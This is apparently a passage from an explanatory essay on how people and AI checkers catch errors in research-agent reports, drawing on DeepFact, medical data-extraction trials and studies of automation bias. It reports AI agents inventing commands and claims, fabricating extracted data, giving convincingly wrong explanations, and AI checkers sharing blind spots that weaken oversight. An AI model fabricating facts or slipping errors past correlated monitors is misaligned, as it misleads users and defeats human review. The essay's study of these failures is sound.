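By this count, even a perfect review of the material that reached AI-Q's orchestrator would, alone, have prevented only about 15 percent of the final-report errors, because the others arose afterwards. The real share may be higher, because the tracing works backward from the end and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the tracing attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

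Some early errors also become harder to see later. In one case, AI-Q's researcher invented a procedure for scheduling cloud computers, including commands that aren't in the official documentation it cited. The orchestrator turned this into a vague recommendation and kept the citation. A reviewer who compared the researcher's note with the documentation could have noticed that the commands weren't there, but the final sentence no longer included any details that specific to check.

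The error rates depend on an automated judge, GPT-5 mini. To check it, two graduate students independently classified 50 sentences from AI-Q, and a third settled disagreements. The judge matched their labels for 76 percent of the sentences. It could therefore be wrong about many individual sentences, and small differences between agents mean little. The check didn't cover the other two systems, and the main analysis left out tables, where many numbers appear.

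Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with the source snippets the notes cited, and the other added an instruction not to use information without citations. They measured citation recall and citation precision. Among sentences that need a citation, recall is the share supported by their cited sources. Precision is roughly the share of citations that are relevant to their sentences.

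| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 | 87.6 | 52.6 |
| Source snippets instead of notes | 69.7 | 94.1 | 52.4 |
| Instruction to use only cited information | 69.6 | 91.0 | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about 5 points without lowering quality. The standard errors for recall were 3 to 4 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The instruction worked much better here than Park and colleagues' results might suggest, but the task was simpler. The model had to leave out anything without a citation, which is visible in the text, rather than disregard one particular claim that looked as well supported as the rest. With either change, about 30 percent of the sentences that needed support still lacked it.

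### How approved facts can make a misleading report

Some problems remain even if every struck claim stays out and every citation is correct. Suppose the traffic study is sound after all, and the reviewer has approved the corrected versions of A and B. A drafting model could write:

*Free buses have drawn people out of their cars: ridership rose 40 percent, and car trips fell by an estimated 3 percent.*

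Both numbers come from approved records, but the first half of the sentence doesn't. The new passengers may have walked before, and the data are compatible with no fall in car trips. A checker that looks only for the two numbers would approve the sentence, but one that splits it into claims should find that no record shows that people switched from cars to buses.

Drafting the report can also undo a reviewer's correction. The reviewer restored the interval in B, but the drafting model may drop it again when it shortens the summary. It may also include the interval on page 4 but leave it out of the conclusion, writing only "car traffic fell". Each sentence that states a claim therefore needs checking against the whole record, including its qualifiers.

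Other faults don't show up in any single sentence. A draft can devote three paragraphs to the ridership figure and one line to the traffic study, or leave out an approved fact that weakens its conclusion. To find these faults, someone has to read the whole draft and compare it with the list of approved records it didn't use.

When a reviewer strikes a fact, the drafting model may also fill the gap with a guess. If no traffic measurement remains, an explicit record such as "no usable measurement of car traffic" gives the model something accurate to write instead.

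### Correcting a draft that already exists

A reviewer sometimes strikes a fact after the agent has written the report, for example because a source is withdrawn late or the reviewer notices a mistake in the text. The reviewer can then ask the agent for a correction. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to the rest of a report when users ask for corrections.

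They tested five research agents, including those of OpenAI and Perplexity, on 266 questions. Each question had an expert checklist of points that a good report should cover. After the first draft, a language model played the user and asked for a missing point, requested a change of format or simply told the agent to reflect and revise. The researchers then measured how often the agent made the requested change and how much it damaged elsewhere. The damage measure, called the break rate, is:

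break rate = previously covered points that got worse ÷ all previously covered points

The agents carried out more than 90 percent of the requests to add a missing point, but in doing so they damaged an average of 31 percent of the points that the first draft had covered. Requests about format damaged 21 percent, although they should not have affected the content. Vague requests to reflect did less damage to coverage, but after such a request, 68 percent of the reports from Perplexity's agent contained no citations.

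Later corrections also undid earlier ones. By the fourth version, Perplexity's agent had kept only 66 percent of the fixes users had requested, even though the earlier requests were still in its input. The agents added more of the missing points and did less damage when they received several requests at once instead of one at a time, so a reviewer should probably collect corrections before sending them.

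The researchers tried two remedies on a smaller set of 75 questions. One turned the request into a detailed editing plan, and the other gave the revision to a separate model that was good at following instructions. For OpenAI's agent, the break rate after requests for missing points fell from 29.6 percent to 16.1 percent with the plan and 10.7 percent with the separate model. But the share of cited claims that their sources supported still fell, by 22.2 points without a remedy, 26.3 with the plan and 30.4 with the separate model. Better coverage came with less reliable sourcing, and that loss outweighs the gain in a system meant to protect checked facts.

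The study has limits as evidence about strikes. Most requests were for additions, so it doesn't show how reliably an agent removes a claim. A damaged point may also be incomplete rather than false. The main tests used agents from 2025, and newer ones may revise more carefully. However, OpenAI's stronger o3 agent still had a break rate of 19.1 percent in a test on 10 questions.

Leaving most of the draft unchanged is safer. If each sentence carries the identifiers of its records, the software can find the sentences that use B or D and have the model rewrite only those. It can then copy the other sentences unchanged and check the new ones against the approved records. Konate and colleagues took a similar precaution with their reporting system by testing rule changes on cases that had worked before. Without this test, 6.06 percent of those cases failed after the changes. When a change had to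 pass the test before it took effect, none failed in the end. With no rule changes, 3.03 percent failed.

Searching by identifier won't find every trace of B. A sentence in the conclusion such as "the town's streets are quieter now" may depend on the traffic study without citing it, so a person still has to reread the summary and conclusion after a late removal.

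## How many errors reviewers catch and why they miss the rest

Each correction to the free-bus facts so far depended on a reviewer noticing an error. Real reviewers often miss errors, even in their own fields. While building DeepFact, Huang and colleagues measured this by hiding claims with known answers among those they asked experts to check.

### Specialists checking reports in their own fields

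The experts were PhD students in fields such as control theory, environmental engineering and public health, and each had published research in the area they checked. Several research agents answered the experts' research questions, and each expert chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The test set has 15 reports, which implies there were only five experts.

A report can contain hundreds of claims, so the researchers sampled about 40 from each, favouring those that were central to the argument or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. Of the 621 claims in the test set, 143 were hidden tests. For 120 of these, the researchers had taken a real sentence and added the kind of error that agents make, such as citing the wrong source, reversing cause and effect or omitting a qualifier. The other 23 were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed against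 the cited source. The experts knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

Working alone, the experts judged 60.8 percent of the hidden claims correctly, despite reporting high confidence. In three further rounds, each with a better AI agent than the last, they saw the agent's verdicts and reasons and decided whether its case was stronger than the existing one. The team told the experts that both agents and people made mistakes, but not how good each agent was.

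| Round | Help available | Hidden claims judged correctly | Claims that needed expert work | Share of all expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents, a general agent, with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact's own checker with GPT-4.1 | About 86% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact's own checker with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

The rise is large, and even the last step of 4.9 points is probably not due to chance alone (95% interval 1.4 to 7.9 points), but the score is easy to misread.

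### What 60.8 percent and 90.9 percent measure

Since 120 of the 143 hidden claims were wrong, someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 83.9 percent. That is higher than the experts scored alone or after the first round with an agent. The score therefore mostly reflects the catch rate and contains very little information about the false-strike rate, which is how often the experts rejected sound claims.

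The overall score doesn't separate the two rates, but it does set limits on them. Experts working alone got 87 of the 143 claims right. If those 87 included all 23 sound claims, the experts caught 64 of the 120 planted errors. If the 87 included none of the sound claims, they caught 87:

lowest possible catch rate = (87 − 23) ÷ 120 ≈ 53 percent

highest possible catch rate = 87 ÷ 120 ≈ 73 percent

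So specialists who knew that someone was testing them missed between a quarter and a half of the planted errors. By the final round they had 130 right and 13 wrong, which puts the catch rate between 89 and 100 percent. The false-strike rate could be anything from 0 to 57 percent, because all 13 mistakes might have been among the 23 sound claims. (These limits assume that the scoring only distinguished supported from unsupported claims, as the paper's tests of automated checkers do.)

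About a month after the last round, the team showed the experts how it had built the hidden claims, and the experts agreed with 99.3 percent of the answers. They could recognise the planted errors once someone pointed them out, so most of the difficulty lay in finding them.

### Would a second look have been enough?

The experts saw the same claims several times, and people sometimes spot a mistake on a second reading without help. The study had no control group that rechecked the claims without an agent, so we can't tell exactly how much of the rise came from rereading. The results for the first round with an agent give some clues. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of claims.

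| Expert's first verdict | Agent's verdict | Claims | Correct after the expert saw the agent's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

Every improvement in this round came from a claim on which the agent was right. If rereading alone had helped much, one might expect a few corrections among the 16 claims that both the expert and the agent had got wrong. This is only limited evidence for the agent, because experts only had to rule on claims where the agent disagreed with the existing verdict. If the expert and the agent had made the same mistake, the expert may never have looked at the claim again.

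Another result is clearer evidence that the agents' arguments helped. The researchers had AI agents do the experts' job, with each agent choosing between its own earlier verdict and another agent's. The resulting verdicts were always more accurate than the other agent's had been. Comparing two reasoned verdicts can therefore help by itself, at least when a language model does the comparing.

Familiarity probably also helped the experts. The shares of time in the first table suggest that they spent a little over half as long on each claim in round 1 as at the start, and about 30 percent as long in rounds 2 and 3. Huang and colleagues attribute the falling effort partly to the experts' growing knowledge of the reports and the evidence. From round 2, experts also had to write down their own reasons when they changed a verdict, which may have made them more careful. Because the agents, the experts'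 knowledge and the instructions all changed together, we can't tell from the study how many of the 30 points came from each.

A reviewer of fact records usually sees each record once, so the figures of 60.8 percent without help and 80.4 percent with one agent are more relevant than 90.9 percent.

### Extraction from medical papers and patient charts

Medical researchers have for decades studied a simpler kind of checking, used when combining many trials in one review. One person copies values such as the number of participants from each paper into a table, and a second person often checks them. Gartlehner (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, cites error rates from earlier studies of 34 to 36 percent when one person worked alone, 16 to 24 percent when a second person checked the work, and 14 to 16 percent when two people extracted everything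 independently.

The largest comparison with AI is *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025), which covered 63 studies and 9,341 values in six ongoing reviews. One team extracted the data in the traditional way, while in the other a version of Claude extracted the data and a person checked them. When the two teams' values disagreed, adjudicators who didn't know which method had produced each value checked the publications. The traditional method was 89.0 percent accurate and the AI-assisted method 91.0 percent. The rates of major errors, which could lead to wrong conclusions, were similar, at 2.7 percent for the traditional method and 2.5 percent for the AI-assisted one.

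The adjudicators could have overlooked a mistake that both teams made, so the true accuracy may be lower. Most of the errors that remained after the human check were values that the paper contained but the table didn't. These omissions made up 5.5 percent of all items with AI and 6.5 percent without it. A checker going down a list of filled-in values has no particular reason to look for missing ones. Fabricated data made up 0.8 percent of the items with AI, even though a person had checked those values against the paper, and 0.5 percent without it.

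Studies of patient charts have found larger gains. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OphthoACR (Ophthalmology Automated Chart Review)*, tested all three arrangements on the records of 91 people who had received a replacement eye lens. One clinician extracted the data by hand, the software extracted them on its own, and a clinician reviewed the software's output alongside the passages it came from. Neuse, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease*, gave three junior doctors and a medical student the charts of 20 patients each. They extracted data from half the charts by hand and checked an AI's extractions from the other half.

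*ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* (Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues, 2025) tested AI alone on 11 papers about preventing falls.

| Material | Reference standard | People alone | AI alone | AI with human checking | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,341 values from 63 medical studies | Adjudicators who checked disagreements | 89.0% | Not tested | 91.0% | Median per study: 125 minutes by hand, 84 with AI |
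| Charts of 91 eye patients | Consensus of three clinical reviewers | 82.3% | 94.3% | 97.1% | Per chart: 25.2 minutes by hand, 80 seconds by AI, 8.8 minutes with checking |
| Charts of 38 patients with bowel disease | Annotation by a clinician | 68% | 69.3%, on a different set of variables | 89% | Median per patient: 9.4 minutes by hand, 3.6 with AI |
| 484 answers about 11 papers | Consensus of two people | Served as the reference | 92.4% | Not tested | In total: 25 to 30 hours by hand, 3.5 with AI |

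I wouldn't read much into differences between the rows. The eye clinic's staff built and tuned the software on records from the same hospital, and the 80-second figure excludes the time needed to prepare the files. In the bowel study, the reference standard was itself not very reliable. Where independent annotators agreed with each other, the standard matched them only 81 percent of the time.

AI alone has also done much worse than the table suggests. Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, found that a commercial review tool got an average of 73 percent of items right in studies of the cost of pancreatic cancer. A quarter of the cost figures were wrong. In Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, only 4.3 percent of the research tool Elicit's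 answers contradicted the human ones, but 45.7 percent left out something important, including 19 of 20 descriptions of what the treatment had achieved. By contrast, Gartlehner reports 96.3 percent accuracy for Claude on 160 items from ten trials.

Many of these tests used models that are now old; Gartlehner and colleagues, for example, used Claude 2.1 to 3.5. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is a plan to repeat the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 trials and to test whether the model can find its own errors.

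How much time checking saves depends on the quality of the extraction being checked. In *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, people needed 36 minutes to extract a paper's data by hand and 13 minutes to check ChatGPT's version. An older tool saved far less time in *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*, where people took a median of 16.4 minutes to extract a trial's data by hand and 13.8 minutes to correct the software's attempt, whereas checking another person's extraction took only 8 minutes. Even in Gartlehner and colleagues' study, the AI-assisted team was slower in one of the six reviews, with a median of 85 minutes against 60.

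These accuracy figures measure the finished table, not the share of errors that the checker caught. A table can be accurate because the checker found many errors or because the AI made few. The eye study allows a rough estimate of the share caught because it tested the same software with and without a clinician. The error rate was 5.75 percent without the clinician and 2.93 percent with one, so checking removed about half of the software's errors, after subtracting any new ones the clinician introduced. That is close to the bottom of the range for the DeepFact experts working alone, even though the eye study's overall accuracy of 97 percent looks far better than their 60.8 percent.

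### Why a stated value is easier to check than a conclusion

The sentence "Car trips fell by 3%" is on page 14 of the university study. A reviewer with that page open can check the record against it in well under a minute, as the judges in Slobodkin and colleagues' study did with short citations.

No single passage contains the claim "Free buses do little to reduce car traffic," and a passage that supports it isn't enough to confirm it, because another study may have found the opposite. The reviewer has to decide which studies count, whether their conditions match, and when to stop looking. During a pilot for DeepFact, the researchers found that checking one difficult claim could take hours because the evidence was scattered across technical papers.

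Judging such a claim also takes very specific knowledge. In the pilot, a specialist in training language models by reinforcement learning worked more slowly and made more mistakes on a report about models that look up documents, although both topics belong to the same small area of computer science. Faculty members were often less alert to fine details than PhD students. Adding a second annotator didn't reliably help, because people outside their exact specialty tended to defer to the first annotator, so agreement between two reviewers may reflect only one person's judgment.

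The chart studies show the same gradient. The clinician who worked by hand on the eye charts got 88.7 percent of surgery dates right, but only 78.9 percent of the entries on complications, which doctors describe in many different ways over several visits. In the bowel study, AI help made the biggest difference for details spread across several notes. Checking that something is absent is also hard. Two ChatGPT sessions in Jensen and colleagues' test agreed on 98.2 percent of the items that a paper reported, but on only 77.2 percent of those it didn't. People face a similar problem, because they have to read the whole paper to confirm that it never gives a figure.

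This is another reason to keep each fact record close to a single passage. The medical results are a reasonable guide to how well people check such records. The DeepFact results are a better guide for conclusions that draw on several sources, and they are much less reassuring.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

One cause of missed errors is automation bias, which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy also fell, from about 82 percent to less than 50 percent.

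The DeepFact experts resisted the agent's errors much better than the radiologists resisted theirs. They kept their verdict on 19 of the 23 claims where they had been right and the agent was wrong. Unlike the radiologists, they had already reached their own verdict, they could read the agent's reasons, and the team had warned them that the agent made mistakes. A reviewer who sees "supported" next to a record before reading it has none of these advantages unless the pipeline's designers provide them.

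Too little trust also lowers accuracy. On 8 of the 40 claims where the agent was right and the expert wrong, the expert kept the wrong verdict. Parikh's *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* describes the same problem among staff who screened patients for cancer trials. When the AI was right but the staff doubted it, the two together did worse than the AI alone. Reviewers can't fix this by trusting the software more, because they would then miss more of its mistakes.

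### Rare errors and long lists

People miss more of what they're looking for when it seldom turns up. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool, much as airport staff search X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. One explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up sooner and come to expect nothing in the next image.

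Nobody in that experiment was reading text, so the numbers won't carry over directly to lists of facts. The direction probably does, and it matters for interpreting DeepFact. Besides the 120 planted errors, 27 percent of the other claims were unsupported, so about 41 percent of everything the experts checked was wrong:

(120 + 0.27 × 501) ÷ 621 ≈ 0.41

The experts rejected two claims in five, so they had good reason to stay suspicious. A reviewer whose list contains one wrong fact in fifty has less reason to be suspicious and may catch a smaller share of the errors than the experts did. Improving the agent may therefore make reviewers worse at finding the errors that remain, though the more important effect is that the list contains fewer errors.

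Reviewers also miss more errors as a session goes on. In Norman Mackworth's classic experiment, *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and about 26 percent in the second. In their pilot, the DeepFact researchers noticed that annotators concentrated well on the first several claims and then deteriorated. They didn't run a controlled test of this, but the observation led them to sample claims and to let experts save their work and return later.

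Fatigue doesn't always have the effect one would expect, though. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a trial in English breast screening, where two readers examine each batch of mammograms. They had the second reader go through the batch in the opposite order, which should help if readers miss more cancers toward the end. Across about 1.2 million women, this made no difference to how many cancers the readers found. The readers were professionals working in short batches, which may have protected them. Someone who works through all 551 points in one of Dong and colleagues' graphs in a single sitting doesn't have that protection.

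### Persuasive explanations

An explanation can help a reviewer check a verdict, but it can also make a wrong verdict more convincing. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si et al., 2023) reports both effects in an early experiment with language models. In it, 80 online workers judged whether claims were true. Some read passages retrieved by a search system, while others read an explanation by ChatGPT. The two groups were about equally accurate, at 73 and 74 percent, and the explanations were much quicker to read. But when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong, the people who relied on it were right only about a third of the time.

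The experiment used the 2023 version of ChatGPT and people with no special knowledge of the claims. Better models write fewer wrong explanations, but nothing suggests that the remaining ones are easier to spot. Danry and colleagues (2025) tested the persuasive effect on its own in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations*. Across 1,192 participants, a false verdict with an explanation shifted beliefs about news headlines more than the same verdict without one. People who generally reason carefully weren't reliably protected. The effect was weaker when an explanation's logic visibly failed, because people found such explanations less credible.

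The judges who grew more confident but less accurate after one-sided AI advice fit the same pattern. DeepFact's more encouraging results are consistent with it too. Its experts also read the agent's reasons, but they knew the field, had already looked for evidence themselves and could check what the agent cited. An explanation seems to mislead reviewers most when they read it instead of the source, as Si and colleagues' workers did.

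A reasonable explanation of the verdict on the short version of B would be "The study found a 3 percent fall, so the claim is supported." What it says about the study is accurate, but it draws the reviewer's attention to the number that matches and away from the missing interval.

### When people and AI do better together

In several of these studies, people working with AI did better than either people or AI alone. In the eye study, the clinician scored 82 percent, the software 94 percent and the two combined 97 percent. In DeepFact's first round with an agent, the agent was right on 104 of the 143 hidden claims (73 percent) and the experts on 61 percent, but together they reached 80 percent.

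The cancer patient screening study that Parikh describes gives stronger evidence because it was a randomized comparison. In a group of 355 patients, research staff working alone classified 71.1 percent of the charts correctly and staff with AI classified 76.5 percent, but the AI didn't make them more efficient. Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that staff with AI were also more accurate than the AI alone.

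*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarizes an analysis of 52 health care studies. AI usually improved clinicians' performance, but a clinician and AI together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed its work to the other. A reviewer who receives a finished list of extracted facts is being handed the AI's work.

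Combining a person and an AI can only work if they make different mistakes. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* attributes the successes in medical imaging to errors that are only weakly correlated, so that each side catches some of what the other misses. The errors in the eye charts also differed. The clinician lost track of complications in patients with many visits and overlooked small signs, such as a note of "trace" inflammation, which the software found. The software sometimes mistook the date of a planned operation for the date of an actual one, an error a clinician can spot by reading the surrounding notes.

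On ambiguous material, their mistakes overlap much more. In *Analysis of article screening and data extraction performance*, which tested an AI platform for literature reviews, human reviewers had also disagreed with each other on 61 percent of the items that the AI extracted wrongly. A human check is least dependable on those items. The reviewer and the software can also agree on a wrong answer, as the DeepFact experts and the agent did on 16 claims. A process that reopens only disputed facts would not recheck such claims until a better checker disagreed.

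## Making review more effective with limited time

A reviewer who misses some errors can still improve a list of facts, and a short calculation shows by how much. Let *p* be the share of facts that are wrong before the review, *c* the catch rate and *s* the false-strike rate. A share *p*(1 − *c*) of the list is wrong and gets past the reviewer, and a share (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) is sound and survives. Among the facts that remain, the share of wrong ones is:

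wrong share = *p*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)]

As an illustration, take 200 facts with *p* = 10 percent, *c* = 60 percent and *s* = 5 percent. The list starts with 20 wrong facts and 180 sound ones. The reviewer catches 12 errors, misses 8 and strikes 9 sound facts, which leaves 171:

8 ÷ (8 + 171) ≈ 4.5 percent

At five minutes a fact, this takes 16 hours and 40 minutes. (The formula treats every caught error as struck. If the reviewer corrected all 12 instead, the wrong share would be 4.2 percent.)

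If a reviewer catches 60 percent of errors and the misses are independent of each other, the chance of catching all 20 errors is 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004 percent. The reviewer would need to catch about 97 percent of errors to have even a 50 percent chance of a clean list. If the misses are not independent, the chance can be much higher. A reviewer who catches everything on 60 percent of days and nothing on the others has the same average catch rate but a 60 percent chance of a clean list. If the list contains even one error of a kind the reviewer never notices, the chance is zero.

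The three rates are invented but plausible. In Wang-Silvanto and colleagues' test of a commercial review tool, an average of 13.35 percent of the extracted items were incorrect, ranging from 6 to 21 percent across studies. Without help, the DeepFact experts caught somewhere between 53 and 73 percent of errors. Five minutes is more than enough for a simple value but far too little for a conclusion that draws on several papers. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers took an average of 114 seconds per extraction task by hand and 83 seconds when checking an AI's draft.

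Review helps only if the share of wrong facts the reviewer strikes (*c*) is higher than the share of sound facts struck (*s*). Striking facts at random makes the two rates equal on average, which leaves the share of wrong facts unchanged. False strikes also matter more as agents make fewer errors. If only 2 percent of facts were wrong (*p*) and the other rates stayed the same, the reviewer would catch 2.4 errors on average and strike 9.8 sound facts, so about four out of five strikes would be mistakes.

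### Adding a second reviewer

Suppose a second person also checks all 200 facts, and either reviewer can strike a fact. If their misses are independent, both miss a given error 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), which leaves 3.2 wrong facts on average. Together they also strike about 18 sound facts, twice as many as one reviewer would.

Some errors are hard for everyone, though. If the agent drops a confidence interval and stores only a fragment of the passage, neither reviewer sees anything odd in the record. Suppose a share *b* of the errors is invisible to all reviewers, while each reviewer still catches a share *c* of the total. The share of errors that *k* reviewers miss is then:

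*b* + (1 − *b*) × [1 − *c* ÷ (1 − *b*)]ᵏ

If *b* is 25 percent, there are 5 of the 20 errors that no reviewer can detect, and each reviewer catches 12 of the other 15. On average, two reviewers leave 5.6 errors and three leave 5.1, and adding more reviewers can't bring the total below 5.

| Arrangement | Wrong facts left | Sound facts left | Wrong share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 20 | 180 | 10% | None |
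| One reviewer | 8 | 171 | 4.5% | 16 h 40 min |
| Two, independent misses, either can strike | 3.2 | 162.5 | 1.9% | 33 h 20 min |
| Two, five errors invisible to both, either can strike | 5.6 | 162.5 | 3.3% | 33 h 20 min |
| Two, independent misses, both must agree to strike | 12.8 | 179.6 | 6.7% | 33 h 20 min |

The arrangement in the last row removes fewer errors than a single reviewer and takes twice the work. It would make more sense for the two reviewers to discuss the records they disagree on. If they miss errors independently, there would be about 27 of these, which would take a little over two hours at five minutes each.

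Two reviewers' lists of errors also give an estimate of the total number of errors, using a method biologists use to count animals. The estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the number of errors that both reviewers found. If two independent reviewers each find 12 of the 20 errors, they will have about 7.2 in common, and the estimate is 12 × 12 ÷ 7.2 = 20. If neither reviewer can see five of the errors but each still finds 12, the overlap rises to 9.6 and the estimate drops to 15. The estimate leaves out the five errors that neither could see, and the larger overlap makes the reviewers look more reliable than they are.

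Hospitals have long relied on second checks, such as nurses checking each other's doses, but the evidence for them is thin. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors compared with single-checking. Many second checks may not be independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* defines an independent check as one in which the first nurse shares no results or expectations with the second. It reports that a 2020 review found only two studies that described their checks as independent, and none that compared error rates between independent checks and those the first nurse had influenced. Staff may also skip most of the check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation with planted medication hazards, participants completed a median of one of the seven double-check steps.

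A second reviewer of facts shouldn't see the first reviewer's verdicts and needs a definite list of things to check. The second reviewer could also be an AI tool. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, propose that one person and one AI tool extract data separately and a second person reconciles the two versions. The two tools they tested scored between 88.8 and 92.2 percent on measures of correctness and completeness, but 4 percent of the extracted data was made up.

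### Checking a random sample

If there is no time for a second full review, a second reviewer can check a random sample of the approved facts. Take the 179 facts left after one review, 8 of which are wrong. A sample of 30 takes two and a half hours. The chance that it contains none of the 8 is:

(149 × 148 × … × 142) ÷ (179 × 178 × … × 172) ≈ 22 percent

The second reviewer also misses 40 percent of the errors in the sample, and so finds none 42 percent of the time.

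By a common rule of thumb, if a checker finds no errors in *n* randomly chosen facts, the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 percent confidence. For 30 facts, that limit is 10 percent, or about 17 percent if the checker catches only 60 percent of errors. The list had 10 percent errors before anyone reviewed it, so finding no errors in a sample of 30 doesn't rule out that the first reviewer caught nothing. To be 95 percent sure that the 179 facts contain no errors, a perfect checker would have to examine 171 of them.

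A sample that does contain errors is more useful because it can trigger further work. For less important outcomes collected by telephone, the analysis plan for *PRECISE*, a trial of the drug pregabalin, has staff check the database against the paper files of a random 10 percent of participants. If more than 10 percent of the entries are wrong, staff draw another sample and lower the acceptable error rate to 9 percent, then 8 percent, and so on until a sample passes. The falling limit makes some sense, since repeated sampling gives bad data more chances to pass by luck.

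A second reviewer should also recheck a sample of the struck facts. In the example, 9 of the 21 struck facts are sound, and rechecking all 21 takes only an hour and 45 minutes. The second reviewer should see the first reviewer's reasons before restoring anything. Without them, a second reviewer with the same catch rate would also restore about 5 of the 12 real errors.

### Choosing which facts to check

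Suppose the reviewer has time to check only 100 of the 200 facts. A random half contains about 10 of the 20 errors, and the reviewer catches 6 of them, leaving 14 in the list. If the reviewer instead used a warning signal to choose a half that contained 16 of the errors, 10.4 would remain. Errors would then make up 5.6 percent of the list, compared with 7.4 percent after checking a random half. That is only slightly higher than the 4.5 percent left after checking all 200 facts, which takes twice as long.

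One way to decide what to check first is to rank facts by the chance that they are wrong multiplied by the damage an error would do. In the free-bus example, fact B comes first because both the answer to the user's question and the calculation in D depend on it, whereas a mistake in the date of the columnist's article would do little harm. Clinical trials set priorities in a similar way. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* describes how staff checked the data behind the main result for all 486 patients and handled the supporting data separately.

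Reviewers can narrow the search further by looking for known signs of error. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* compares random checks of questionnaires with electronic filters that picked out suspicious entries. For the number of children, random checks found 9 mistakes in 800 entries, while the filter found 12 in 223. For age at marriage, the filter raised many false alarms, and its advantage was not statistically significant. A research pipeline could flag records with a missing date, a number that isn't in the passage or a source that the agent never opened.

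Selective checking misses errors if the wrong items are selected. *Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian units. Those that double-checked only high-risk drugs during preparation had about six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as those that double-checked all drugs (95% interval 2.1 to 18.6). The survey can't show that selective checking caused the errors, since units may have introduced it because they already had more errors, or the units that use it may report more of their errors.

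#### Disagreement between AI checkers

Another option is to have several AI checkers judge every fact and send a person the cases on which they disagree. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, an audit of the UCR archive. Researchers use the archive's 128 datasets to test programs that classify time series, such as heart traces or electricity readings. The audit traced each dataset to its source. One came from a study of whether airway pressure could reveal bleeding in pigs, but the task in the archive is to identify which of 52 pigs produced each trace. The audit concluded that 52 of the datasets pose no real-world prediction problem, and that in 41 the test data were not independent of the training data.

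One AI agent read the sources and drafted a record for each dataset. It had to quote the decisive sentences and was not allowed to fill gaps from memory. A second agent read every listed source before it saw the draft, then marked each decisive claim with a verdict such as "confirmed with quote", "contradicted" or "omitted by draft". Two more agents, Claude Opus and GPT Astra, derived all the verdicts again from the records, and another agent reconciled the two versions. The authors decided every verdict that the agents disagreed on or that the reconciling agent had low confidence in. For contested datasets, they reread the sources themselves.

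This is a sensible use of limited human time, and anyone can inspect the evidence because the team published it for every verdict. But the published protocol doesn't include the number of verdicts the authors decided or the error rate for those on which the agents agreed. The protocol is a good model for organising a review but weak evidence of how many errors such a review misses. Claude Opus and GPT Astra also worked from the records, not the original sources. If both earlier agents had misread a source, the later ones could have agreed on the wrong verdict, and it would not have gone to a person for review.

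#### Errors that the checkers share

Agreement between AI checkers can hide a mistake they both made, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 6 of the 20 wrong facts. If their misses are independent, 1.8 wrong facts on average get past both. If they miss the same 6, all 6 get past both, and the checkers never disagree about a wrong fact. The reviewer would then see fewer disputes and might conclude that the list had fewer errors.

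Different AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, they often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Using a different kind of AI checker may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another type of AI judge made errors in the same places when grading against set criteria.

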